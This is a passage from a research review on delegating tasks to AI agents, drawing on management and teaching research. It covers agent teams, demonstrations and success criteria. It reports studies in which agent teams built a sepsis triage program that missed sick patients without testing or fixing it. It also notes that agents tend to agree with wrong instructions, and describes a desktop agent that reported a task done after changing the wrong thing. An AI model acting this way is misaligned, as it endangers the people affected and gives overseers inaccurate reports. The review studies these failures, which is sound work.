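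They tested it with GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems from ArXivMath, a set of research-level questions. Agents working independently solved 8 (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and the new system solved 18 (78%). In another test, ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure gained up to 13 percentage points, but which one was better depended on the task. This agrees with contingency theory, which holds that no single way of organizing suits every kind of work.

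These experiments test how to organize agents, not how to specify tasks. Every arrangement received the same math problems, and it was clear what counted as an answer. The results suggest that management research is a good source of ideas, which is a weaker claim than any of the four premises about a particular way of writing instructions.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the premises because it looks for the mechanism as well as the effect. It studies diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else, seen in psychology experiments on bystanders in emergencies.

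In one of their tasks, agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient. The agents cannot meet both, because treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients therefore costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

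With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases that was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models. In another task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, so more capable models do not consistently do worse in teams.

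In the sepsis transcripts, the teams' agents were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it if they did notice, which may explain why the teams did worse. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviors, the single agent's average advantage over the team fell from 24 points to 4. They did not assign the behaviors at random, so some other difference between careful and careless runs could explain the drop. The language model that labeled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for each label. In the news task, the same behaviors explained the gap much less consistently.

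Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the project manager set out the safety requirements for everyone. On its own, the document raised the sepsis score by about 15 points, but almost none of that gain came from more testing or fixing. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made the coders' individual decisions more cautious.

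A diagnosis and a remedy from research on people therefore both held up in teams of Claude models, the only models in the study. The cause may still differ, since a human bystander may worry about looking foolish, while Srinivasan and colleagues point out that agents learn in training to follow specifications closely and that staying within an assigned module is often sensible. On that reading, the handover is partly at fault, because the project manager assigned each coder a module but asked nobody to check the whole.

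### Learning later and working well now

A delegator who borrows from research on teaching should check what the studies measured. *Learning versus performance* (2015), a review co-written by Robert Bjork, distinguishes learning, a lasting change in what someone can do, from performance, what an instructor can observe during training. Performance is often a poor guide to learning. *Feedback at Test Can Reverse the Retrieval-Effort Effect* gives the example of retrieval practice, in which trying to recall material can produce better long-term retention than rereading it, even though such difficulties appear to slow students down at the time. Healy, Kole and Bourne (2014), in *Training principles to advance expertise*, likewise find that what makes training efficient often makes its effects less durable.

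Suppose the sales manager asks a junior to reconstruct last month's report from memory before starting this month's. The junior may take longer to finish this month's report but write better ones by spring. An agent would also take longer, but the exercise would not change its weights, so its reports in spring would be no better.

This weakens the first premise wherever the evidence comes from a test that students took later, without the support. Such a test can underestimate or overestimate how much a practice would help a delegator. Students who rely on an example may do badly once the teacher takes it away, but a manager can leave the example in place permanently. Teachers sometimes withhold help so that students will learn from the struggle, but a delegator has no such reason to withhold it from an agent. The delegator needs to know how well people work while they have the support, and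 fewer teaching studies report that.

### Differences in motivation, memory and readiness to agree

Lattimer and colleagues do not expect every finding about people to apply to agents. They note that agents don't have human incentives, often fail to carry lessons from one task to the next even with a memory system, and tend to agree with what someone tells them even when it is wrong. Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second agent is a weaker check than a second person. That may be one reason mutual review did so little for the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied.

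Other researchers set similar limits on what carries over from people to agents. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that groups of agents can have coordination and routines, but warns against assuming that they have motivation, trust or moral accountability. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls human management structures a reasonable starting point, but notes that they are based on human constraints that agents may not share.

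These differences most weaken practices that depend on the worker's motives or relationship with the manager. They matter less for practices that supply information, and an agent's poor memory makes a written specification more valuable. The tendency to agree is a bigger problem, because a manager who relies on juniors to point out contradictory instructions may not get that warning from an agent.

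None of this shows that good managers of people make good managers of agents. *ParallelPilot* (2026), which describes an interface for supervising several coding agents at once, reports that six participants across its two studies used comparisons with managing people to explain how they coordinated agents. But it describes whether training in management practices would help people supervise agents as an open empirical question, and adds that some of those practices might create misleading expectations.

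### Calling an agent an employee

Comparing AI agents to human juniors could also make the delegator careless. Fortune (2026) reported on an experiment in which managers found fewer errors in a document when they believed an AI "employee" had written it. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) put the drop at 18% and described a study of more than 1,200 managers.

The study behind these reports had less clear-cut results. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and analyzed experimental data from 813 of them. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained deliberate errors. The researchers told one group that the documents came from an AI tool, another that they came from an AI employee named ALEX-3, and a third that they came from a human employee named Alex.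 Across the whole sample, these descriptions made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes.

The effect appeared only among the 23% of surveyed managers whose companies already list AI agents on an organizational or workflow chart. In this subgroup, managers who thought they were reviewing ALEX-3's work scored about 7 points (16%) lower on a measure of review accuracy than those who thought they were reviewing a tool's output, who averaged 44 out of 100. Requests for an additional review rose by 22 points from a base of 50%, even though an unnecessary request cost the manager money. Managers also assigned about 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system. Describing the author as a human employee produced no comparable decline in accuracy.

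If the same 23% held among the managers in the analysis, the subgroup had about 190 people, or a little over 60 per description, which is a small sample for a precise estimate. Companies also chose whether to put agents on their charts. Wiles and colleagues found that AI use, industry and company size did not explain the pattern, but other differences between the companies could.

The descriptions also differed in more than the job title. The finance managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves, while those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. Some of the drop in scrutiny may have come from checking an established colleague's work rather than one's own draft. In an interview with Dunham (2026) in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles similarly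 says that people who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they start calling the spreadsheet Steve, they may come to think that Steve made the mistake.

Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who is responsible for its errors. A company can do that and still write the agent's instructions as it would for a new hire. The experiment began after the drafts were finished, so it did not test whether managers who imagine a new employee while writing a request check the result less carefully.

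## Worked examples

Experiments on worked examples go back to 1985, when John Sweller and Graham Cooper published a series of studies on students learning algebra. They suspected that solving a lot of problems slows learning down, although many teachers at the time believed that this was how people learn to solve them.

### The classic experiment

In the usual design, one group of students solves a series of practice problems. Another group gets the same problems in pairs, reads a written-out solution to the first problem in each pair, and solves only the second. Everyone then takes a test without examples.

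Suppose the task is to solve (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *d* for *a*. A beginner typically compares the equation with the goal, *a* alone on one side, and looks for a step that brings them closer, which psychologists call means-ends analysis. Subtracting *b* looks promising, but *b* is inside the fraction, so the beginner has to try something else. *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples* (Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues, 2022) summarizes Sweller and Cooper's reasoning that this search uses up working memory because the learner has to keep many pieces of information in mind at once. A student can reach *a* = *cd* − *b* this way and still not notice the general rule, which is to undo the division before the addition. A student who reads the solution doesn't have to search and can think about why undoing the division comes first.

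A manager can benefit from a worked example even if the junior never learns the rule behind it, because following last month's report line by line may be enough to get this month's right.

### How much worked examples help students

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) found that worked examples had an average effect of *g* = 0.48 on mathematics performance. According to the University of Delaware, where Barbieri works, this is an average gain of about 18 percentile points. The meta-analysis covered 43 articles, which reported 55 studies and 181 effect sizes. Most of the articles were about middle school students learning algebra or geometry.

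Studies that used only correct examples found larger effects than studies that used incorrect examples, either alone or mixed with correct ones. The benefit was smaller when teachers also prompted students to explain the examples to themselves. It was about the same whether students used the examples to learn a new skill or to practice one they had already seen.

Barbieri and colleagues' finding about incorrect examples is uncertain because they compared results across studies that may also have differed in their students, topics and tests. Wesenberg and colleagues reviewed seven studies that directly compared a mixture of correct and incorrect examples with correct examples alone. The mixture worked better in six, especially where the teacher told students to compare the two solutions. A manager may therefore help a junior by showing them a rejected report next to an approved one, as long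 as the junior knows which is which and looks for the differences.

### Expertise reversal

Guidance that helps beginners can hinder people who already know the material. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains this in terms of working memory. Beginners have no procedure of their own, so written guidance supplies one. Experienced people already have one in long-term memory and have to check the guidance against it, which takes up working memory without giving them anything new.

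If the manager gives a ten-step guide to an analyst who has written sixty of these reports, the analyst has to work out whether step four matches the usual method or changes it. Kalyuga uses "expertise" to mean fluency in one class of tasks, so even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper, and the same analyst may be a beginner at writing forecasts.

Wesenberg and colleagues describe two other explanations. Learners who get only examples may skim them, because they can finish the lesson without really taking part. Learners who already understand a method also need to practice recalling it, and solving problems gives them more of that practice than reading solutions does.

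The evidence for expertise reversal covers many kinds of guidance besides worked examples. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports on a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which combined 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Students with little prior knowledge learned more with a lot of support than with a little (*d* = 0.505, on nearly the same scale as *g*), but students with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with less support (*d* = −0.428). The pattern was strongest in higher education and weaker in language and the humanities.

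In some fields, worked examples may keep helping learners as they advance. Montpetit-Tourangeau, Dyer and colleagues (2017), in *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy*, cite studies in which examples of legal and medical cases helped both beginners and more advanced learners. They suggest that skills with fewer fixed rules take longer to master, so examples stay useful for longer. Their own experiment cannot test this, because all 61 physiotherapy students studied worked examples. It compared two follow-up exercises, and the better one improved performance on new problems for both beginners and advanced students.

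Another possible reason is that an experienced lawyer or analyst may know the method but not what this particular client or manager prefers. An analyst who has worked with sales totals does not need a guide to adding them up, but may not know whether this manager wants two blunt paragraphs of commentary or a full page of cautious commentary. One approved example could settle that.

### Examples for people doing a job

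Workers use examples to do their work rather than to pass a test, as students do. *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared five ways of training crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online for people they never meet. The tasks were difficult web searches that could be approached in many ways, and the workers were new to them. Showing workers examples of expert work did better than the other methods on nearly all measures.

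This is closer to delegation than most classroom research, since the requester cares about the search results and probably not about the worker's education. But someone has to produce the expert examples. A follow-up by Doroudi, Kamar and Brunskill, *Not Everyone Writes Good Examples but Good Examples Can Come from Anywhere*, examined whether ordinary workers' output, in this case reviews comparing products, could serve instead. An office that keeps its old reports could likewise use them as examples.

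### One sample row and three readings of a request

The expert web searches probably helped mostly by teaching a method, but an example can also fill a gap in the specification. In the case below, the worker can already do the arithmetic, and the example helps only by showing what the manager means.

The manager asks for "October sales by region." The sales file lists orders, cancellations and returns, so "sales" could mean at least three things. In September, the North region had $50,000 in orders, $4,000 in cancellations and $2,000 in returns. The South had $30,000 in orders, $2,000 in cancellations and no returns. In October, the North had $60,000 in orders, $9,000 in cancellations and $3,000 in returns.

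| What "sales" might mean | North, September | South, September | North, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | $50,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Orders minus cancellations | $46,000 | $28,000 | $51,000 |
| Orders minus cancellations and returns | $44,000 | $28,000 | $48,000 |

Now suppose the manager adds one row from September's approved report: "North: $46,000." The worker can recalculate September's figure in all three ways and see that only orders minus cancellations gives $46,000. The October figure for the North should therefore be $51,000.

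The choice of row matters. The South's row ($28,000) would rule out only the first reading, because the South had no returns in September. A worker guessing among the remaining readings would be right one time in three without a row, one time in two with the South's row, and every time with the North's.

The row works only if the worker can open September's data and thinks to check it. It also rules out only the interpretations that conflict with it. If the manager excludes staff purchases, but the North's staff bought nothing in September, the row is the same whether or not staff purchases are counted.

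Examples are a good way to supply information that the delegator doesn't realize is missing. A manager who copies a row from an old report shows how to calculate sales, as well as which currency to use and how to round, without having to notice that "sales" is ambiguous. The instruction "subtract cancellations but not returns" is shorter and easier to follow, but the manager has to notice the ambiguity to write it.

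Examples are much worse at conveying prohibitions. If September's report contains no customer names, the worker cannot tell whether the office forbids them or the author didn't need them. The report also won't show whether its author uploaded the customer list to an outside website while preparing it.

### What demonstrations did for earlier models

A demonstration is a solved case in an AI system's prompt. A few-shot prompt contains one or more demonstrations, and a zero-shot prompt contains none. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) outlines the history. In 2020, Brown and colleagues showed that a large language model could do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In 2022, Wei and colleagues added intermediate steps to the examples, which made them worked examples in the teacher's sense, and models then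 got better at reasoning. The same year, Kojima and colleagues got models to reason in steps without examples by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step."

Cheng and colleagues tested whether demonstrations still help more recent models. They gave open models from the Qwen2.5, LLaMA3, Gemma2 and Ministral families, with up to 72 billion parameters, two sets of math problems: GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and MATH, which is harder.

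On GSM8K, few-shot prompts at first appeared to beat zero-shot prompts because of a flaw in the scoring software. Every prompt included an instruction to put the final answer in a box, written in a standard mathematical notation, but the software scored the last number in the response instead. Models given examples copied the format of the examples, which happened to suit the software. Without examples, models often gave correct answers that the software marked wrong. After the researchers corrected the scoring, zero-shot prompts did best.

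The models could do the math, but the task specification left out how the software would read their answers, and the demonstrations supplied that information. When the researchers replaced the questions and reasoning in the demonstrations with "xxx" and left only the closing phrase "So the answer is...", the demonstrations still helped somewhat under the original scoring. The benefit disappeared when they replaced that phrase as well.

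With the scoring corrected, demonstrations improved the accuracy of older or weaker models, including LLaMA2-7B, Qwen-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, but rarely helped the stronger ones. Demonstrations written by the more capable models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max worked better than the traditional ones and in a few cases beat zero-shot prompts, but the gains were limited. In most settings, accuracy barely changed when the researchers replaced half of the demonstration text with "XXX". The stronger models seem to have made little use of the demonstrations.

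### Demonstrations that make reasoning worse

Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, can do worse with worked examples in the prompt than without them. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested three Qwen3 models and two others, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. For each test question, they added the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 solved ones to the prompt, with the full reasoning.

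| Test | Drop with one demonstration | Drop with three |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, a high school math competition | about 6–16% | up to 35% |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 1–5% | 4–8% |

Accuracy fell for all five models on both tests, though the exact size of the drop on AIME 2025 is uncertain because it has only 30 problems. An unfamiliar style of reasoning is unlikely to be the cause, since two of the models had trained on reasoning from the same source as the demonstrations.

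Wang, Liang and colleagues identify two causes. The model may treat a similar problem as the same problem and copy steps from it, or it may fail to identify which part of the method carries over. One test problem asks how many ways people can sit on a row of 16 chairs so that nobody has neighbors on both sides. This rules out three people in a row but allows two. In the demonstration, items could not be next to each other, and the solution listed every forbidden pair. The model could have reused the method of listing what the rule forbids. Instead, it wrongly ruled out any two people sitting next to each other.

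Their main example of copying is less convincing. The problem asks about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The demonstration also used the digits 1 to 8, and split them into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model then correctly concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18, but the researchers count this as a mistake. The eight digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the difference between the two sums to be a multiple of 11. The difference must also be even, because the total is even, and it is at most 16, because four different digits add up to at least 10. It must therefore be zero. The model may still have copied the step without understanding it.

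Wang, Liang and colleagues also tested a simple fix. A reasoning model first writes its reasoning and then its answer, and the demonstrations can influence both:

P(reasoning, answer | question, demonstrations) = P(reasoning | question, demonstrations) × P(answer | question, reasoning, demonstrations)

In the fix, the model writes its reasoning with the demonstrations in the prompt, then answers from a new prompt that contains only the question and that reasoning. This recovered part of the loss, but accuracy was still lower than without demonstrations.

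A more elaborate version did better. The model first lists how the solved problem and the new one are alike and how they differ, then works out which techniques should carry over. It solves the new problem from those notes, without access to the demonstration's solution. With this method, GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 48% on AIME, up from 34% with no demonstration. The reasoning model o1-mini gained only 2.7 points. Extra steps alone can improve results, but Wang, Liang and colleagues report that the method beat other ways of using additional computation, so the demonstrations probably contributed something.

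### Correct examples that mislead

Correct demonstrations can lower accuracy on a simple task. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked open models from several generations to label movie reviews as positive or negative, with 32 demonstrations in each prompt. They then edited some demonstrations and updated the labels to match. For instance, "I can say this film is wonderful" (positive) might become "I can't say this film is wonderful" (negative). Although every label was still correct, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, in some cases below the level with no demonstrations.

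Qiu and colleagues therefore distinguish whether an example is correct from whether it is useful, and measure usefulness as

usefulness of an example = error rate without it − error rate with it

If a model makes mistakes on 10% of reviews without a particular example and on 14% with it, the example's usefulness is −4 percentage points, even if its label is correct. Qiu and colleagues think the model uses the whole set of examples to infer what kind of input is likely. After many examples in which a negation reverses the meaning, it may start to reverse the meaning of ordinary sentences too.

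An office could make a similar mistake by choosing an unusual month's report as its example. Suppose the September report correctly covers only three regions because the West region was closed for repairs. A worker who uses it as a model may leave the West out of October's report too.

### Demonstrations for agents

The math and review experiments gave models clear questions with definite answers, so a demonstration had little to add to the specification. Requests to agents are often vaguer. Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, compared vague and precise requests. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 85 Google Slides tasks, 43 with vague descriptions, such as "make this slide look more professional", and 42 with precise ones.

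Some runs included a recording of someone doing the task. A flat recording listed every click and keystroke in order. A hierarchical one grouped the same actions under headings such as "Select title element" and "Apply bold formatting." Each task ran three times in each format and counted as passed if at least two of the three runs succeeded.

| Demonstration | Vague tasks passed (of 43) | Compared with no demonstration |
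|---|---|---|
| None | 33 (76.7%) | – |
| Flat list of actions | 37 (86.0%) | 6 tasks better, 2 worse |
| Actions grouped under headings | 39 (90.7%) | 6 tasks better, none worse |

None of the formats made a significant difference on the precise tasks, where pass rates stayed between 85.7% and 88.1%.

The advantage of grouped actions over no demonstration is statistically significant (*p* = 0.031), but the advantage of grouping over a flat list is much less certain. Xing and colleagues compared a version that had only the headings and action types with the flat list across all 85 tasks, and it did better on three and worse on one. If the two formats were equally good, a split at least that uneven across four tasks would occur about 62% of the time. Grouping takes little effort and may well help, but this experiment cannot confirm that it does.

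The results are also more informative about method than about preferences. The demonstrations helped with problems such as adding text to a slide with no text box, where the agent without a demonstration tried to write in a nonexistent box. The software that checked the vague tasks accepted any reasonable change. When the request was to make a title and subtitle consistent, it required both to have the same font size and weight but accepted any size and weight. The experiment therefore did not test whether an agent can learn a manager's taste from a recording.

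### Longer tasks on a computer

A demonstration can help more on longer tasks. In *UI-Mate*, Tencent's Hy Frontier Team (2026) tested an agent that operates ordinary desktop programs using the screen, mouse and keyboard. The team used demonstrations to convey the file names, templates and habits that users leave out of their requests.

The system divides a recording into subtasks, each with a goal, a list of actions and a condition for deciding that it is finished. The agent's prompt always includes the full list of goals, but gives detailed actions only for the current subtask. The recording contains no screen coordinates, so the agent has to find each button on the live screen. If the recording and the screen disagree, the agent should go by the screen.

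On 33 office tasks, each involving three to five programs, one demonstration raised the share of runs that succeeded completely from 17.2% to 35.4%, and average progress through the tasks from 67.9% to 81.1%. The agent also took an average of 216 steps instead of 173, partly because without a demonstration it often stopped after finishing only some of the repeated parts of a job.

Another of the team's tasks, in a program for making video games, shows how a demonstration can keep an agent from changing the wrong thing. The agent had to choose which bullet a character fires. Without a demonstration, it found the right bullet but attached it to one copy of the character in one level, then reported that it was done. The demonstration opened the character's reusable template instead. The two changes look almost the same on the screen, but with the demonstration, the agent changed the template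 and passed the check.

On 30 tasks from another benchmark, a demonstration raised the average score from 40.3% to 65.8%. The researchers had picked tasks that the agent failed without a demonstration and that a stronger agent could solve, so this gain is not an estimate for typical work. Even in this selected group, scores fell on four tasks.

Every demonstration in these comparisons showed the same task the agent then had to do, which is a bigger limitation for delegators. In the office tasks, a stronger agent had already completed the job. A manager who hands over September's report as an example wants October's, which is a related task with different data. The Tencent team also recorded people doing 45 related but different tasks, but has so far run only a small pilot with them. The agent had also been trained specifically to use demonstrations, including ones that did not fit the screen,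 so a general-purpose agent might benefit less.

### GPT-6 Astra and a robot

A demonstration can improve an agent's plan without improving its results. In *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated two-armed robot on 42 tasks. The model used camera images to decide where each gripper should go, and ordinary planning software moved the arms. Some runs began with a demonstration of the same task with the objects in different positions, given as either 16 images or a written record of the arms' positions and commands. The researchers told the model to follow the order of the demonstration but not to copy its coordinates.

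| | No demonstration | Images | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score out of 100 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 35.2 |
| Objects passed between arms by way of the table | 9 | 15 | 13 |
| Objects dropped | 26 | 20 | 17 |
| Collisions between the arms | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Gripper closed on nothing | 47 | 50 | 53 |
| Cost per attempt | $4.94 | $5.11 | $5.84 |

The scores come from 111 attempts and the other figures from 42 of them. The model did learn something from the demonstrations, because it passed objects between the arms more often and dropped fewer. But Wang, Dang and colleagues conclude that neither kind of demonstration clearly changed the overall score.

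In one task, the robot has to flip a game tile and add it to the end of a row. A single arm cannot do both. The model never passed the tile to the other arm without a demonstration, but it did with either kind of demonstration. It then knocked over the row while pushing the tile into place and scored zero. The demonstration had shown a different grip for that push, but the model did not copy it.

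The written record included that grip only as numbers, and the model was poor at precise movement regardless of what it had read. It mainly lacked the ability, so a fuller specification would not have fixed the problem. Giving the model predicted distances for the objects in each camera image helped it grasp them, and raised the score more than the demonstrations did.

### Is the harm expertise reversal?

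Examples helped LLaMA2-7B, did little for larger Qwen2.5 models and harmed reasoning models. This pattern resembles expertise reversal, in which examples help beginners but hinder experts. However, the results come from different experiments with different examples, and other evidence fits the comparison poorly.

Qiu and colleagues found larger drops in smaller models and on harder tasks. This is a problem for the idea that expertise causes the harm, because the most capable models should then suffer most. Wang, Liang and colleagues found that their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, also got worse, but they do not report that its greater capability made it suffer more than the others.

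Kalyuga's explanation applies to guidance the learner doesn't need. If the reasoning models hadn't needed the demonstrations, comparing them with the new problem should not have raised scores above the zero-shot level. But the comparison raised o1-mini's score on AIME by 2.7 points, a small gain, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output gained 12 points when it could also revise its reasoning. The demonstrations may therefore have contained something useful that the models could not extract while they were also solving the problem.

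The other explanations for expertise reversal fit AI models even less well. A person who gets too many examples may lose interest or miss out on practice, but examples can't deprive a model of practice because its weights don't change during the task.

Copying explains more of the results. It would account for why very similar problems did damage, and why the model partly recovered when it answered without the demonstrations in its prompt. It also fits an experiment in which copying could help little. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed the names of fruits on a hidden grid, gave models a list of fruits visited on a random walk through it, and asked which fruit was two steps to the right of another. The models did poorly with no demonstrations and better as the number rose to 32. Each demonstration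 arranged the fruits differently, so copying its answers would not have worked, and the models could only learn from it how to use the walk. Matsutani and colleagues also measured the models' internal activity and found that the models had formed a map of the grid just as well without demonstrations, but relied on it more when they had them.

This is still indirect evidence, since the fruit task is very different from competition math. A better test would give models of different ability demonstrations that all use the same method and differ only in how closely their wording resembles the new problem. The harm should grow with the resemblance if copying is the cause, and with the model's ability if expertise is the cause.

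The two explanations call for different remedies. A manager should take the ten-step guide away from an experienced analyst. If an agent's problem is copying, the manager can keep the example but say what to take from it: "Use September's report for the layout and the definition of sales. Take every figure and the list of regions from the October file." The manager could also ask the agent to list the differences between the two months before it starts, as Wang, Liang and colleagues had their models do with math problems. Nobody in these studies tried either instruction on an office report.

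## Explicit success criteria

A junior who works from last month's report still has to guess which of its features matter. A success criterion reduces the guessing by stating a condition the finished work must meet, such as "the total must match the accounts department's figure." Both people and AI agents can use it to learn what the delegator wants. It also gives people a target to work toward, and research on people suggests that targets have drawbacks as well as benefits.

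### Specific goals

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham are the best-known advocates of goal setting. In a typical experiment, some people get a specific and difficult goal, such as checking 50 invoices in an hour, while others hear only "do your best." People with the specific goal usually achieve more. Even Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, who criticize goal setting in *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), call this result clear across hundreds of experiments and thousands of participants.

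A specific goal focuses people's attention and gives them an unambiguous way to judge how they are doing. A difficult one also shows them how far they still have to go, which makes them try harder and persist longer. Locke and Latham say these effects depend on the person being committed to the goal, able to reach it, and free of conflicting goals.

The advantage is less reliable on complex tasks. Ordóñez and colleagues cite several experiments in which people given specific, difficult goals performed worse than people told to "do your best", and one in which a performance goal interfered with learning in an air traffic control simulation. Someone focused on hitting a number is less likely to try other methods and find a better one. A junior employee writing a first sales report may therefore do better without a two-hour deadline, even if an experienced analyst would benefit from one.

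Agents don't need to be motivated as employees do, but they sometimes stop too early. Without a demonstration, the desktop agent in the Tencent team's experiments often finished only some of the repeated parts of a job. A criterion that the agent can check for itself, such as "the report has a row for each of the four regions", could keep it working, though not by increasing its commitment.

### Rubrics

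A rubric lists several criteria and describes levels of quality for each. A rubric for the commentary in the sales report might define weak commentary as repeating the totals, and strong commentary as identifying the largest change since last month and explaining it with evidence from the sales file.

*Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2023 meta-analysis of 21 studies, which found that rubrics improved students' academic performance by about *g* = 0.45. An effect of that size means the average student with a rubric does better than about 67% of students without one. The results varied a lot, and some studies found no benefit. None of the eleven factors tested, including students' age and the number of criteria in the rubric, reliably explained the differences.

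Jonsson and colleagues therefore looked more closely at 15 of the better studies. In the successful ones, teachers explained what the rubric meant and how to use it. Students also produced work, received feedback on it or assessed it themselves, and then revised it. The researchers found this pattern by comparing a few studies after the fact, so it is a plausible but untested explanation. It does suggest that handing over a rubric without further support is a poor use of it.

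Some critics object to rubrics altogether. Royce Sadler argues that no list of criteria can capture everything an expert notices in good work, and that students learn what quality is by judging real examples. Harry Torrance warns of "criteria compliance", in which students satisfy the list instead of thinking for themselves. Jonsson and colleagues reply that these criticisms rest mainly on anecdotes and personal experience. Sadler's objection is more serious for a delegator, because a manager may not mind a worker who merely complies with the criteria, as long as the criteria cover what the manager wants.

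People who write instructions for agents often leave criteria vague or omit them. Zietsman (2026), in *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts*, had three AI models score 34 context files, the standing documents that give an agent background on a project. The most common kind of file gave instructions for doing the work but not for judging whether it was complete or correct. The files were weakest on how to treat different kinds of data, which is where the sales manager's privacy rule would belong. The scores are rough. The three models' average totals for the same files were 2.2, 2.5 and 3.7 out of 5, and Zietsman wrote the highest-scoring file.

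### What a narrow goal does to the rest of the job

Ordóñez and colleagues describe an experiment by Barry Staw and Richard Boettger in which students proofread a paragraph for a college brochure. The paragraph contained grammatical errors and obvious content errors. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students given an explicit goal of correcting either grammar or content. The students with a narrow goal may have assumed it described the whole job. If so, they did worse because they misunderstood the task, and an AI agent could make the same mistake.

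People with several goals may also favor the ones that are easier to measure. In a stock selection task by Stephen Gilliland and Ronald Landis, participants had goals for both quality and quantity. When both goals were difficult, they sacrificed quality to meet the quantity goal.

In the early 1990s, the retailer Sears set its auto repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and they overcharged customers and made unnecessary repairs. Ordóñez and colleagues argue that managers should treat goals like prescription medicine, with careful dosing and attention to side effects.

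Locke and Latham replied in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* According to CBS News, they accused the critics of relying too much on anecdotes and of generally poor scholarship. The critics answered in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009). By the critics' account, Locke and Latham conceded that one experiment had linked goals to cheating but questioned whether the finding was typical, and pointed out that they had been among the first to warn about the dangers of goals.

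The critics' best argument is that most laboratory tasks give people no opportunity to cheat and no unmeasured work to neglect, so even a large collection of such experiments would show the benefits of goals but not these harms. This explains why the evidence is lopsided, but it doesn't show that the harms are common. Sears's repair shops could have been dishonest for other reasons, and a list of companies that did badly after setting goals leaves out those that did well.

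### The multitask model

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how a reward for one part of a job can harm another part, even if the worker is honest. In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others.

The idea works in a much simpler version. Suppose a junior has 10 hours for the sales report. The junior spends *h*₁ hours on the totals, which the manager checks, and *h*₂ hours looking for suspicious figures, which nobody checks. Each extra hour on the same part achieves less than the hour before, so the junior's payoff is

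payoff = *r*₁√*h*₁ + *r*₂√*h*₂, where *h*₁ + *h*₂ = 10

Here *r*₁ is the strength of the reward for good totals, including any bonus, and *r*₂ is the strength of the reward for finding suspicious figures, which may be no more than the satisfaction of careful work. The junior does best by dividing the time so that a little more of it would be worth the same on either part. This happens when

*h*₁ / *h*₂ = (*r*₁ / *r*₂)²

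The last column below shows what the report is worth to a manager who cares equally about both parts (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂).

| Reward for totals compared with reward for finding suspicious figures | Hours on totals | Hours on suspicious figures | Value to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Twice as strong | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Three times as strong | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |

If the manager doubles the reward for the totals, the totals improve, but the junior spends three fewer hours on suspicious figures and the report as a whole gets slightly worse. In a fuller version of the model, the junior can also work longer hours, so the manager must weigh the extra effort on the totals against the neglect of everything else. Holmström and Milgrom showed that if the unmeasured work matters enough, an employer may do better to pay a flat salary than to offer a bonus for easily measured work.

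The model depends on the two parts competing for the junior's limited time. If the junior could look for suspicious figures while adding up the totals, a bonus for the totals might improve both.

### An experiment that gave coding agents access to the tests

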